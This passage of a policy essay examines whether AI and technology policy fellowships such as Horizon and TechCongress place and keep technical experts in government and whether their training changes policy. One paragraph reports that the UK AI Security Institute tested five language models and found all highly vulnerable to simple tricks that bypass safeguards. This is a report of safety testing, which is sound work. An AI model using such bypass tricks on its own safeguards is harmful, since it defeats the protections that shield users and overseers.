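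One estimate put the number of people building AI systems in the United States at about 519,000 in March 2026. CSET's older definition, which relied on occupation alone, would have given nearly 28 million. Job titles were also a poor guide. Only about half of the advertisements for data scientists were for work on developing AI, so a policy office that hires a data scientist for AI expertise could easily get someone who has never built a model.

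The 519,000 figure is an estimate of supply and doesn't show a shortage. Employers posted about 331,000 advertisements for AI development jobs in 2025, but a job may be filled within a week or stay open for a year, and the study did not measure how long jobs stayed open. The study also leaves out nearly all AI policy work, because drafting rules about AI models doesn't help to build the models. At most, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita show the size of the pool from which policy employers could try to recruit experienced builders.

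Chip designers and information security specialists may be the most important group, but they are also the least studied. Both appear on every list of what AI governance needs, and the 2022 chip rule showed how valuable one could have been. Yet neither was among the five occupations that CSET examined most closely for shortages. The case for a shortage therefore rests on what people in the field say and on the high salaries these specialists can earn elsewhere. This case is plausible and stronger than the one for computing graduates, but it lacks even a rough count of vacancies.

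Employers said that few people combine technical depth with political judgement or a talent for ill-defined questions, and there is no reason to doubt it. But no occupational category covers these people, so the usual statistics on jobs and wages can't show whether demand for them exceeds supply.

Fellowships and government agencies could answer much of this from their own records by publishing, for each post, what training it required, how many applicants had that training, how long the post stayed open and whether anyone turned it down because of the pay. Job advertisements are a poor substitute for these records in Congress because offices there hire largely by word of mouth. Moore suspected that most congressional jobs are never advertised.

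## Who was placed, and who stayed

TechCongress and Horizon regularly publish how many people they have placed and how many stayed in policy afterwards. These totals don't show whether there was a shortage of engineers, but the biographies published with them show a more mixed group than the word "technologist" suggests.

### Counting placements

In a January 2026 job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that more than 80 of its fellows had received full-time placements since 2022 and that it was preparing 35 more for that year, its largest class so far. It also said the fellowship had helped "100+" experts into posts. That figure probably includes people selected but not yet placed, since 80 and 35 make 115. Horizon's count begins in 2022, the year of Open Philanthropy's first class, so it seems to include that class's 15 people as well.

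The results of Horizon's other programmes, which reach far more people, don't belong in this total. Horizon said it had supported over 1,000 people through events, advice and headhunting, and that this had led to "many dozens" of job changes. But someone who attends a workshop and later takes a job in Washington might easily have taken it anyway. Horizon has much stronger grounds for claiming credit when it has selected and trained someone and paid them for a year.

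*2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon's call for its 2026 class, advertised a 100% placement rate. A year later, the call reproduced by Binghamton University gave a matching rate of "nearly 100%", so presumably at least one person had not been matched with a host.

TechCongress has placed nearly 140 people in Congress since 2015, including 15 in 2026, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, an essay by Khan, a TechCongress manager. In December 2025, TechCongress gave a total of 130 in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Adding the 15 from 2026 makes 145, so both totals are evidently approximate, though the difference is too small to matter.

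TechCongress placed 14 fellows in 2025 and aimed to recruit 20 for 2026, but only 16 arrived in Washington that January. Its later list of placements, *Where They're Serving*, names 15 of them, leaving out a doctoral candidate in computer science. TechCongress may have lacked the money for 20 fellows, or it may have found fewer good candidates than it wanted. A lack of money would be consistent with the claim that able technologists are queuing to get in, while a lack of good candidates would count against it.

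### Six of fifteen, or thirteen of fifteen

Open Philanthropy published a biography of each fellow in its 2022 class, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Readers can use the biographies to count how many fellows were "technically trained", but the count depends heavily on how they define that term.

Under a strict rule, a fellow counts as technically trained if their biography shows a completed or ongoing degree in computing, machine learning or engineering, or a job building or running computer systems. A looser rule also accepts any degree in a natural, medical, health or cognitive science, or in information security.

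| Training shown in the biography | Fellows | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, machine learning or engineering | Einstein, Katz, O'Shaughnessy, Pouget, Srinivasan, Yang | Yes | Yes |
| Biology, medicine, health, cognitive science or information security policy | Attal-Juncqua, Jackson, Keller, Korol, Pan, Pannu, Watney | No | Yes |
| Law or security studies | Cooke, Rogers | No | No |
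| **Total** | **15** | **6** | **13** |

The class was therefore 40% technical under the strict rule and 87% under the looser one. All six fellows who met the strict rule were among the ten AI fellows.

A few of these decisions could go the other way. Krystal Jackson's master's degree was in information security policy and management, and counting it as technical would raise the strict total from six to seven. Two people pass the loose rule on degrees in public health or health policy, and without them the loose total would be 11. The strict rule also unfairly excludes two biosecurity fellows, a microbiologist and a physician, who plainly have technical training for that subject. Counting those two would raise the strict total from six to eight.

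Open Philanthropy's grant record lists five fellows in Congress or federal agencies, and only two of them pass the strict rule. Lisa Einstein, who had studied computer science and international policy at Stanford, went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Max Katz, a physicist who had helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers while working at Nvidia, went to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. The four fellows with the clearest record of machine learning research all went to think tanks.

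The funders argued for getting experts into government, but only two people in this class with a computing or engineering background went directly there. Open Philanthropy had never promised engineers, however, and think tanks may be a good place for researchers, particularly if officials use what they write.

TechCongress recruits engineers more deliberately, and a higher share of its fellows pass the strict rule. Judging by the biographies it published, nine of the 15 fellows placed in 2026 pass, including a cryptography engineer from LinkedIn, a software developer with two computer science degrees and a data scientist who had built semiconductor manufacturing models at Intel. Two of the other six list political science degrees. The biographies are only a few lines long, so some of the six may have technical training that doesn't appear there.

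TechCongress lists each fellow's policy areas. Surprisingly, these include AI for all six fellows who fail the strict rule but only three of the nine who pass. The cryptography engineer works on privacy, cybersecurity and consumer protection, the software developer works on consumer protection, and one data scientist helps the House Appropriations Committee run its proceedings more efficiently. By contrast, a former technology consultant with a political science degree works on AI and energy.

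Fifteen people are too few to support a general rule, and "AI" in a short list may mean a bill on data centres or one on model testing. The lists also leave out some relevant work. Alexander Koch, an engineer with machine learning experience, handles export controls and semiconductor policy for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which is about as close as a fellow could get to the advisers' favourite example. Still, fellows in this class did not get AI portfolios because of a computing background. Offices seem to have been willing to take product managers and consultants who had worked around technology, or perhaps the engineers preferred other subjects.

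### From STEM degrees to journalists

In its early years, TechCongress could easily identify technical people by their degrees or experience in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, Khan recalls. As technology policy spread into housing and health care, it widened the definition and took journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists. For 2026 it tried recruiting in four new areas: climate, digital service delivery, space, and criminal justice. It has since settled on climate and energy, government innovation, and how government funds and conducts science.

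A sceptic could say that placing people without computing expertise dilutes the programme. An economist in a congressional office doesn't address the lack of computing knowledge that TechCongress set out to fix. If the number of places is fixed, giving one to a specialist in energy permits leaves one fewer for engineers. Counting journalists as "technologists" also makes the headline total harder to interpret, because it no longer includes only people who could have answered Travis Moore's question about anonymised data.

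Khan's explanation is that TechCongress was learning what Congress needed. She writes that offices and committees were "eager to receive people with unique blends of experiences". Her explanation is credible because hosts choose their own fellows, so TechCongress would have had trouble placing people they had no use for. But the hosts also got the fellows free, and Khan doesn't report whether they preferred the newcomers to engineers. TechCongress could show whether they did by publishing the average number of offers that fellows of each background received.

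Both readings may be right, because offices could sincerely want economists while engineers remain scarce. But the change does undermine the claim that policy employers especially want technical credentials. An office that is happy with a software engineer one year and a public health researcher the next probably wants a capable extra person who knows a subject its staff don't.

Horizon has never had a strict technical standard. It accepts coursework or self-study and has taken historians and lawyers. But its description of the problem has become looser. In its 2025 call, Horizon wrote that government struggled to find and keep "the requisite technical expertise". In its 2026 call, it wrote that government "needs people who understand" new technologies, which is a more accurate description of the people Horizon recruits.

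Horizon began with technical people who knew no policy, but it has also added a faster route for people who already know government. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, advertised in the same 2026 call, places experienced professionals with a policy or government background in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. That fits the sceptics' view that an office in a hurry often lacks knowledge of the institution.

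### What counts as staying

Horizon has reported that all of its former fellows went on to full-time policy and public service positions or to graduate programmes. It has also reported that over 90% moved into full-time roles in policy and government.

The 100% and 90% figures count different things, so the gap between them doesn't show a decline. A fellow who leaves to start a doctorate, for example, counts as a success only by the broader measure. Both figures appear in *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, which dates from July 2025, though only the lower one appears in the 2026 call.

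Suppose Horizon has 20 former fellows. Nineteen accept policy jobs when their fellowships end and one goes to graduate school. Horizon can correctly report placement rates of both 95% and 100%. Over the next two years, eight of the 19 leave for AI companies. That leaves 11 of the original 20, or 55%, in policy, but neither published figure has to change, because both describe what people did straight after the fellowship.

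Neither figure measures retention in the stricter sense, which is the share still in policy on a stated date. Horizon also doesn't say how many people are in the denominator. In 2025 it referred to "dozens" of alumni, many of whom must have finished recently. It may have dropped the 100% claim in 2026 because a former fellow had gone into industry, or because someone shortened the page.

Many fellows had worked in policy before they started, which is another weakness in the figures. About half the 2022 class had held a policy or government position. Joseph Keller had been a senior director of congressional and federal relations at the American Psychological Association. Jess Rogers had worked on nonproliferation treaties at a national laboratory, and Katarina Watney had been a contractor for the Departments of Defense and State. Jackson had already been a fellow at the Center for Security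 and Emerging Technology, on the same project that hosted the new fellowship. When people like these take another policy job, the programme may have improved their prospects, but it hasn't moved them into the field.

Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows to see whether Horizon had changed their careers, at a time when it had placed a little over 50. All of them felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Their accounts have some value because they know their own plans best, but they were talking to a charity that was deciding whether to recommend a programme they had benefited from. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

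A fairer test would exclude fellows with earlier policy experience, follow the rest for three years, and compare them with finalists who narrowly missed a place. Horizon surely knows who those finalists were. If 80% of the fellows and 30% of the near misses were working in policy after three years, the fellowship would deserve a good deal of credit. If the shares were 80% and 70%, it would mostly have picked people who would have gone into policy anyway.

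TechCongress uses a much narrower measure. It reported that 35 of its 130 fellows, about 27%, had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025. The five most recent were among the 14 fellows who served in 2025, a somewhat higher rate than the average for earlier classes.

These results can't be meaningfully compared with Horizon's 90%, because Horizon would count a fellow's move to a federal agency or a think tank as a success, while TechCongress doesn't count such moves towards the 35. TechCongress' measure suits its aim of getting Congress to hire technologists itself, and a quarter is respectable by that standard. At least one of the five, Rahul Hebbar, took a permanent job with the committee that had hosted the fellowship, where the work covers export controls on emerging technology.

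TechCongress describes the 35 as alumni "serving as staffers", but it reached that number by adding five new hires to an earlier 30. The total is a count of current staff only if none of the 30 had left. It much more likely includes everyone who ever moved from the fellowship to a staff job, so fewer than 35 former fellows probably work in Congress now. The figure also doesn't show whether offices hired another technologist when the first one left.

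British evidence is hard to compare with this. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs three-month fellowships in which people carry out research projects, and its *Winter Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* describes those projects. These fellowships have a different purpose from a year on a senator's staff. It would be reasonable to judge them by the quality of the research, even if some of the fellows never took a policy job.

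### The government hires its own

Fellows who want to stay in the executive branch depend on federal hiring, which has changed sharply since 2023. In October 2023 the Biden administration's AI order started a recruitment drive, the National AI Talent Surge. In the first five months agencies hired over 150 people directly and technology programmes brought in another 22, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). By November 2024 the Office of Personnel Management was reporting more than 250 "AI practitioners" in the drive's first year.

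The drive was larger than any of the fellowships, but the government counted an even wider range of people than they did. The task force included anyone in an "AI or AI-enabling" role, which covered computer scientists, software engineers, sociologists, economists, lawyers, programme managers and the recruiters hiring for these roles. The new staff looked for ways to cut waiting times at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans follow their medical care, so much of their work had little to do with making rules about AI.

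The task force published an estimate of unmet need, which career advisers had not done. Agencies planned to hire over 500 more people by September 2025 and reported that they needed another 350. This is the closest thing to a vacancy count for federal AI staff, though it doesn't separate engineers from lawyers. It also excludes the Department of Defense, which planned to hire over 9,000 people by fiscal year 2025. Shortly before the department made that plan, auditors had found that it couldn't fully identify its existing AI workforce.

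Two of the technology programmes, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Corps, received more than 2,500 applications for AI and related roles in the two weeks after Biden's order. They expected to take on 114 technologists in all of 2024. As at TechCongress, many people applied even though government, as the task force acknowledged, could not match private salaries for technical roles.

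Most of the recruits did not stay long. Angelica Quirarte had helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year. In April 2025, Quirarte estimated that about 10% of them, or roughly 25, still worked for the federal government, as Bennett reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*. Quirarte had resigned 23 days into the new administration, so the estimate doesn't come from current personnel records. But several other former officials also told Bennett that the administration had quickly pushed out most of the group.

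The way the government had hired them made this easier. To hire quickly, it had let agencies make temporary appointments of up to four years. New permanent staff also start on probation, when agencies can dismiss them much more easily. When the administration set out to shrink the workforce, many agencies cut their probationary staff, as the Government Accountability Office describes in *Federal Workforce* (2026). Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency fired hundreds of recent technology hires as part of those wider cuts, according to Bennett. The cuts did not require anyone to decide that AI expertise was useless, and in the same month as Quirarte's estimate, the White House budget office told agencies to recruit people with experience building and running AI systems.

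The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by March 2026 more than 387,000 federal employees had left since the inauguration through firings, layoffs and buyouts, while the government had hired about 123,000. CISA, which had hosted Einstein and where Horizon said in 2025 that some of its alumni worked, lost nearly 40% of its staff in a year. A former fellow who joined the agency in 2024 and lost the job in 2025 would still count in Horizon's figures as having moved into government when the fellowship ended.

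These events make it unreasonable to blame a fellowship for every alumnus who left federal service, or to treat a poor retention rate after 2024 as proof that technical people don't suit government. They also show that a donor can pay for someone's first year in policy but can't ensure that the next job lasts, a risk the funders' case somewhat neglects. Congress may be safer in this respect, since its members hire their own staff and the cuts were in the executive branch.

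The government then began recruiting technologists again. In December 2025 it launched the US Tech Force, which hires engineers for two-year terms and is run by Scott Kupor's office. It aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March and offered most of them about $130,000 to $195,000 a year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The bottom of that range equals the base salary of a regular Horizon fellow in 2027. By comparison in hiring, the earlier drive had brought in about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 class, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

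By May 2026, ten people had started work through Tech Force. In Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), Kupor called federal hiring a "heavyweight process" and said his office had been clearing up confusion among agency staff about which of the usual hiring rules applied. One of those rules gives priority to laid-off federal employees, a group that had recently become very large.

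Recruitment then sped up. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that about 500 engineers had started by mid-November. That was half the original goal, but Kupor said the programme was "going really well" (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). In about six months the government had taken on several times as many engineers as Horizon has placed fellows of all kinds since 2022, though few of the engineers are likely to be writing AI policy. The episode still supports the funders' complaint that the route into government is slow, because the number of people who had started rose from 10 to 500 between May and November while pay and the number of posts hardly changed.

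Tech Force has the same problem as the fellowships, because its terms also run out. The US Digital Corps was designed to lead from a two-year fellowship to a permanent federal job. Its largest class yet finished in July 2026, according to *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026). *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would give other federal technology fellows a quicker path to permanent posts. If the bill passes, it could help Tech Force's first engineers when their terms start to end in 2028.

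## Whether technical training made the difference

To find out whether technical training improved policy, evaluators have to look at what fellows did in their host offices and ask whether equally able people with different training would have done it too. Length of government service is a poor measure, because a fellow can stay ten years without improving a single rule, or fix a bad clause and return to a technology company within the year. Several evaluators have described the fellows' work, but very few have compared it with anyone else's.

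### Ten fellows and seven supervisors

David Shorr's 2018 evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, is the most detailed account of technologists at work in Congress. TechCongress had hosted 13 fellows by then, according to FedScoop, and Shorr interviewed ten: both members of the 2016 class, three from 2017 and five who were still serving. He waited until the serving fellows' third month so that they would have something to report. The seven supervisors in the evaluation, four Democrats and three Republicans, had managed eight of the ten fellows.

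Shorr asked what made a TechCongress fellow effective and was not looking for weaknesses in the programme. Shorr took its success as evident from its placements, its satisfied hosts and the fellows' productivity. Questions about how TechCongress was run went into a separate, confidential report. Although the evaluation describes the work well, it is therefore a poor test of whether the work was valuable.

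Seven of the ten fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped staff hearings, and five had used meetings with visitors to the office. Three had taken part in roundtables, and three had written internal memos or reports. Only two had worked on bills, and one on amendments. Learning to write letters was fairly easy, but fellows disagreed about their worth. One thought letters shamed the recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared about an issue should legislate.

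Most fellows spent their year on oversight and preparation, and any quick learner could do much of that work. This differs from the career advisers' picture of an engineer who spots the flaw in a legal definition.

The evaluation's best evidence that technical training mattered comes from meetings with companies and lobbyists, who visit congressional offices to explain how a technology works and what a proposed rule would do to it. Some committee offices hold these meetings almost constantly. Fellows and supervisors told Shorr that having a technologist in the room to check the visitors' claims was helpful. A capable generalist could run the same meeting but might not notice that a claim about encryption was false. This fits Travis Moore's experience in 2013, when he had nobody but a lobbyist to ask about anonymised data.

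Shorr's other examples are more mixed. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. A careful lawyer could have caught that, although someone who had worked on privacy might have been more likely to look. Another fellow rang other congressional offices that were pushing technology proposals the fellow thought misguided, and sometimes talked them out of it, which probably did take technical judgement. A third worked in an office that mainly needed another person, and took over a colleague's job two months into the fellowship until the office found a replacement.

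One of the fellows with the most policy experience denied that engineering explained their success, and claimed to be "an activist more than a technologist". This fellow thought the important skills were thinking strategically and breaking a problem into pieces small enough to act on. In their view, engineers brought more depth than an office could use, and the depth was useless without that pragmatism. Another fellow worried about being overconfident on technical subjects outside their own field, after clashing with two other fellows who apparently didn't understand an issue that this fellow knew well.

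The supervisors praised the fellows highly, partly for things that have little to do with technology. One senior manager told Shorr that the fellow "just made us so much faster", which any good extra member of staff might do. Another came closer to what the advisers promise, saying the fellow had added a layer of expertise to the office's policies, like going from ordinary television to high definition.

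A supervisor who had also worked with AAAS fellows, most of whom have doctorates, preferred the technologists, finding that the AAAS fellows had trouble getting beyond their research specialty and knew less about how government works. This suggests that more scientific training doesn't always lead to more useful advice. Another supervisor said fellows often lacked a political filter, meaning a sense of whether an improvement would get attention or make a difference to people back home.

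Two Senate offices hired their fellows when the fellowships ended, which is more persuasive than praise for staff they did not have to pay. Senator Ron Wyden's office hired Chris Soghoian, and Senator Brian Schatz's office hired Sunmin Kim. Seven of the 13 fellows had finished by then, and at least one of the five others who had finished would have liked to stay. But each office had known its fellow for a year, and might have been just as keen to keep a good lawyer with no technical training.

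### Scientists beside ordinary staff

One study of the science fellowships directly compares fellows with regular staff. For *Science communication in Congress* (2023), Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues interviewed 58 congressional staff who handled energy, natural resources and science for individual members. They also surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had completed a year as fellows in Congress between 2015 and 2019.

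Akerlof and colleagues distinguished two uses of science. In "strategic use", an office looks for evidence to support a position it has already taken. In "substantive use", it looks for evidence to help it decide. Staff found substantive use harder, partly because they lacked time, contacts, access to research and information in a form they could use. The fellows reported fewer of these barriers, yet they used science for policy "in largely identical ways" to the staff. *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that both groups most often used science to support established positions.

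So scientific training apparently made research easier to find and use, without changing what the office wanted it for. That is unsurprising, since a fellow works for a politician who has usually made up their mind. It seriously weakens the hope that a scientist in the office will lead the senator to new conclusions. It matters less for the advisers' argument about technical detail, because an office that has already decided to restrict chip exports still needs a definition that works. Akerlof and colleagues didn't measure the quality of drafting. They also relied on people's accounts of their own work, using interviews for one group and the survey for the other.

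A result from California is much more favourable to scientists. Since 2009, the California Council on Science & Technology has run a fellowship that has placed 172 scientists with doctorates in the state legislature and, later, the executive branch. Its leaders describe the results in *15 Years of California’s Science & Technology Policy Fellowship*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. For the first decade, they hired outside consultants to find out whether fellows' technical input affected which bills passed, improved or failed.

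In a survey after those ten years, former fellows described what had happened when they pointed out incorrect technical interpretations. Of the 67 who took part, 89% reported that the office had changed course, and 56% said this happened weekly or monthly. Sam Blakeslee, a former state senator, gave a reason to believe them, saying that fellows read the journals and can tell when a lobbyist is misusing poor science.

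This evaluation comes closer than any other to counting the effect the advisers promise. But the fellows judged their own influence, and "changed course" could mean dropping a bill or rewording a talking point. Committee staff or a bill's opponents would presumably have caught some of the errors anyway. The fellows also covered every branch of science, so the figure is weak evidence about AI in particular.

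The Council at first chose fellows almost entirely for their academic achievements, with interviews that resembled short oral exams, and a few of the early fellows struggled to settle in. It now looks first at whether candidates could lead, and then at how well they communicate and work with others. Scientific and technical ability comes last of the five criteria, behind dedication to the programme's purpose and how much the candidate would gain from the year. Because every serious candidate has an advanced degree, this ranking shows only what separates good fellows from bad ones among people with that training. To learn whether the degree is necessary, the Council would have to admit some people without one.

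A former California fellow argues in *Science Legislative Fellow Advisors for State Legislatures*, the abstract of a talk to the American Physical Society (APS), that fellows are as valuable for how they think as for what they know. Andrew Zwicker, a physicist in the New Jersey Senate, told the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) much the same. He said scientists break a hard problem into small parts, which helps with any proposal, so he doesn't want fellows confined to science. The self-described activist said advocates also break problems down this way. If the main benefit is clear thinking, a good economist or lawyer could provide it too.

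Legislators' complaints often concern time and staff. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, an interview study on health policy, found that legislators valued non-partisan research but underused it because of how their institution works. The proposed remedies include limiting how many bills members may introduce, balancing bills and staff better, and allowing enough time to read each bill. A fellow would help with the staffing, whatever their training.

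Regular reviews of AAAS fellows in federal agencies address a narrower question. USAID's *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* covers 133 fellows at the American aid agency. Programme managers asked each fellow's mentor separately whether the fellow's scientific input and policy input were evident in the office's work. The distinction is sensible because a scientist can become a very useful administrator without using much science. The report concludes that fellows provided needed expertise and "exceptional support". But it came from the programme's own managers, including the contractor that employed the fellows, and it had no comparison group of non-scientists.

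Other published figures are about careers. *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that seven states have adopted science fellowships for their legislatures and that over half of the former fellows went on to jobs with the legislature or a state agency. AAAS reports that 84% of its alumni translate scientific content to address complex problems. Neither figure shows an effect on a law or programme.

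### A randomised trial of something similar

The study with the strongest design in this area is *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021), a trial on child and family policy that did not place anyone in an office. It randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to get help from researchers or to a control group, and 226 researchers either to take part or to receive ordinary training in how to engage with policymakers.

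In the treatment group, a trained go-between first asked each office what it was working on and what evidence it needed. The organisers then matched the office with a small team of researchers who knew the subject, coached the team on working with Congress, and arranged meetings. The office could then ask for a briefing, a fact sheet or comments on a draft bill. Control offices received publicly available research materials but no introductions.

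Over the next six months, the offices in the trial introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those referred to research evidence in some way. About 23% more offices in the treatment group than in the control group introduced such a bill. The two groups were equally likely to introduce bills on children and families in general, and they had not differed in the six months before the trial.

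Staff in the treatment group also rated research 7% more highly as a way to understand issues, but not as a direct basis for policy or as support for a position already taken. Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence* slightly overstates the effect on legislation. It describes 23% more bills, but the trial's result was about the share of offices.

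Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that contact with experts changes what Congress writes. It doesn't show that the bills improved, since a bill counted as a success if it cited findings or called for a study, even if it was badly designed. Crowley and colleagues measured bill introductions and did not follow the bills to a vote. They were also testing a programme they had helped to develop.

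The trial is even further from a test of engineers in AI policy. The experts stayed outside the office. The control offices had no comparable helper, so some of the effect may have come from having an attentive person on call. The result could even count against fellowships, because if a few well-arranged meetings are enough to change a bill, an office might get much of the benefit of an expert without anybody paying a year's salary. Meetings might also draw in experts who would never leave industry, such as chip designers.

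Experiments on briefings suggest that any adviser's influence is limited. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) used field experiments in an American state legislature to test how information affected legislators' positions. Staff briefings increased support for bills on average, apparently by making legislators less uncertain, and had the most influence on bills that a legislator was already inclined to favour. Cues from close colleagues determined far more positions than earlier research had suggested. A technical adviser might therefore do more good by convincing one respected member than by writing many excellent memos. However, Zelizer varied the information and did not test whether the briefer's training mattered.

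TechCongress could run a reasonable comparison of its own. Fellows often have offers from several offices, which means many offices must have missed out on a fellow they wanted. An evaluator could compare these offices' amendments, letters and hearing questions over a year with those of the offices the fellows chose. The two groups would differ somewhat because fellows choose among their offers, but the result would still be more useful than another set of testimonials.

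### Tracing a change to one person

A good case history follows a decision from the first draft to the result and shows what one person contributed. The highlights that fellowships publicise rarely include that much detail.

When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Remco Zwetsloot in 2023 for highlights from Horizon's first year, he described a fellow who had helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free COVID home tests and masks. By his account, the fellow was valuable because they filled a critical role in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. He didn't mention any knowledge of biology or computing that the job required. Someone with experience in logistics might have done it as well or better, and the job had no connection with AI. Zwetsloot expected most of the fellowship's benefits to be more "nebulous and long-term", with more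 people available to answer policymakers' questions about technology.

TechCongress used the work of two former fellows as case studies when it trained its 2026 class. B Cavello supported an effort on algorithmic accountability in Senator Wyden's office in 2021, and Lacey Strahm worked on national data privacy for the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2022. Technical knowledge could easily matter for both subjects. For example, a law on automated decisions has to define which software it covers, and a careless definition might include every spreadsheet. But TechCongress does not identify a clause that either fellow wrote or corrected, and neither effort became federal law in that Congress. Advice can be good even when a bill fails, and later drafters may reuse the wording, but people outside the office can't tell what the fellows' training added without seeing the drafts.

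Julie Lin, another TechCongress fellow, designed hardware at Microsoft before going to Congress in 2022. Some of Lin's work there dealt with education and training the workforce for technology, and Lin found that having volunteered for a tutoring charity helped with it. Lin also missed the measurements engineers use to track progress. In Lin's experience, even people inside Congress often can't tell why one bill suddenly moves and another doesn't. That will be even harder for an evaluator to work out a year later.

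The 2023 repair of the chip rule is a much clearer case of technical knowledge changing a regulation. Whoever thought of the density measure almost certainly understood chip design, but the published rule doesn't name them. They may have been a career official, an outside expert or an engineer at a competing company, so the case shows that the knowledge was needed, but not that a placement programme is the way to get it.

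### Where the work is itself technical

All these doubts concern people who give advice, and they largely disappear when a public body has to do technical work itself. A senator's office can send letters and hold hearings without an engineer, even if it does so less well. But Britain's AI Security Institute can't test whether a model can help with a cyberattack unless it employs people who can build and run the test and recognise when the model has failed for reasons unrelated to its ability.

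In May 2024 the institute published test results for five large language models. Its researchers had asked the models more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology, given them hacking challenges, and tried simple tricks to get past their safeguards. Every model they tried the tricks on was highly vulnerable. Lawyers and economists could have commissioned these tests or written a sensible policy about them, but could not have run them. Without people who could, the government would have had to rely more on the companies' own tests.

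The institute's exemption from normal pay limits makes sense because this kind of work needs research-level skill in machine learning and specialist knowledge of security or biology. An ordinary computing degree doesn't provide either.

A test result improves policy only if it affects a decision. A company might strengthen a safeguard because of a result, or a minister might read it and do nothing. The institute's example therefore shows that technical staff were necessary for the tests, but the effect of the tests requires separate evidence. The example also does not show that technical training matters in Congress. A career adviser who cites it to persuade a computing graduate to apply for a Senate fellowship is using evidence about a different job.

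TechCongress has occasionally placed people in jobs more like the institute's. Moore told the House committee in 2021 that a team of fellows had piloted a Congressional Digital Service, which helped fill gaps in Congress's technology that the pandemic had made urgent. Technologists were the obvious people for that work, which may have helped Congress function better but didn't improve its rules about AI.

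### From 100 placements to an effect

The following calculation uses invented shares to show how large the gap can be between placing people and affecting policy. Suppose a programme places 100 people.

In the middle case, 40 of the 100 would have gone into policy without the programme, so it brought in the other 60. Half of those 60 take posts that someone equally able to do the technical work would otherwise have filled, which leaves 30. A third of the 30, or ten people, do work that depends on technical judgement, and two of the ten use that judgement to change a decision that matters.

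| People left after each step | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed by the programme | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Would not have entered policy otherwise | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Did not displace someone equally able to do the technical work | 12 | 30 | 72 |
| Had work that depended on technical judgement | 2.4 | 10 | 48 |
| Changed an important decision through that judgement | 0.24 | 2 | 24 |

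The optimistic estimate is 100 times the pessimistic one, although none of the individual guesses is unreasonable. Horizon's first class cost about $191,000 per fellow, so 100 placements at that price would cost $19.1 million. Each person who changed an important decision would cost about $800,000 in the optimistic case, $9.6 million in the middle case and $80 million in the pessimistic case. A cost of $9.6 million would be low for closing the gap in the 2022 chip rule a year earlier, but far too high for improving a letter to an agency.

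Nobody has measured any of these shares for AI policy fellowships, and Founders Pledge's interviews with Horizon fellows give only a hint about the first. Displacement is probably low during a fellowship in Congress, where the post is usually an addition to the staff, and higher afterwards, when a former fellow competes for a permanent job. Even then, the loss is smaller if the person who misses out finds other work in policy.

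TechCongress publishes fellows' subject areas but not their tasks, so its data don't show what share of their work depends on technical judgement. Shorr's list of letters and hearings suggests that the share may be fairly low in congressional offices, though it could be close to 100% at a testing body. For the last step, the California survey gives a figure of 89%. Using that figure in the middle column would give about nine people instead of two, but only if correcting a misreading counts as an important decision.

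The calculation also omits some benefits and harms. Training may help someone who would have entered policy anyway arrive sooner or do the job better. But a fellow may have given up useful safety research to go to Washington, or may give confident advice that turns out to be wrong.

Luck would make the results hard to interpret even if somebody measured every share. A programme that averages two successes per 100 placements has roughly a one-in-seven chance of getting none from its next 100, and about the same chance of getting four or more. Horizon has placed a little over 80 people, so even a complete record of what they achieved might not show whether the programme was good or just lucky.

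## Whether the funders' interests undermine the case

A fellow who changes an important decision counts as a success in that calculation, whichever way the decision went. Critics of the fellowships ask whose aims the change served. They suspect that many of the people who reach Congress under the neutral-sounding label of "technical expertise" share a wealthy funder's opinion about which dangers from AI matter most. Some also suspect a financial motive, because the funder had links to AI companies.

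### The fellows Politico found

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators who were helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue, according to a Fortune newsletter about the investigation, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees involved in writing AI rules.

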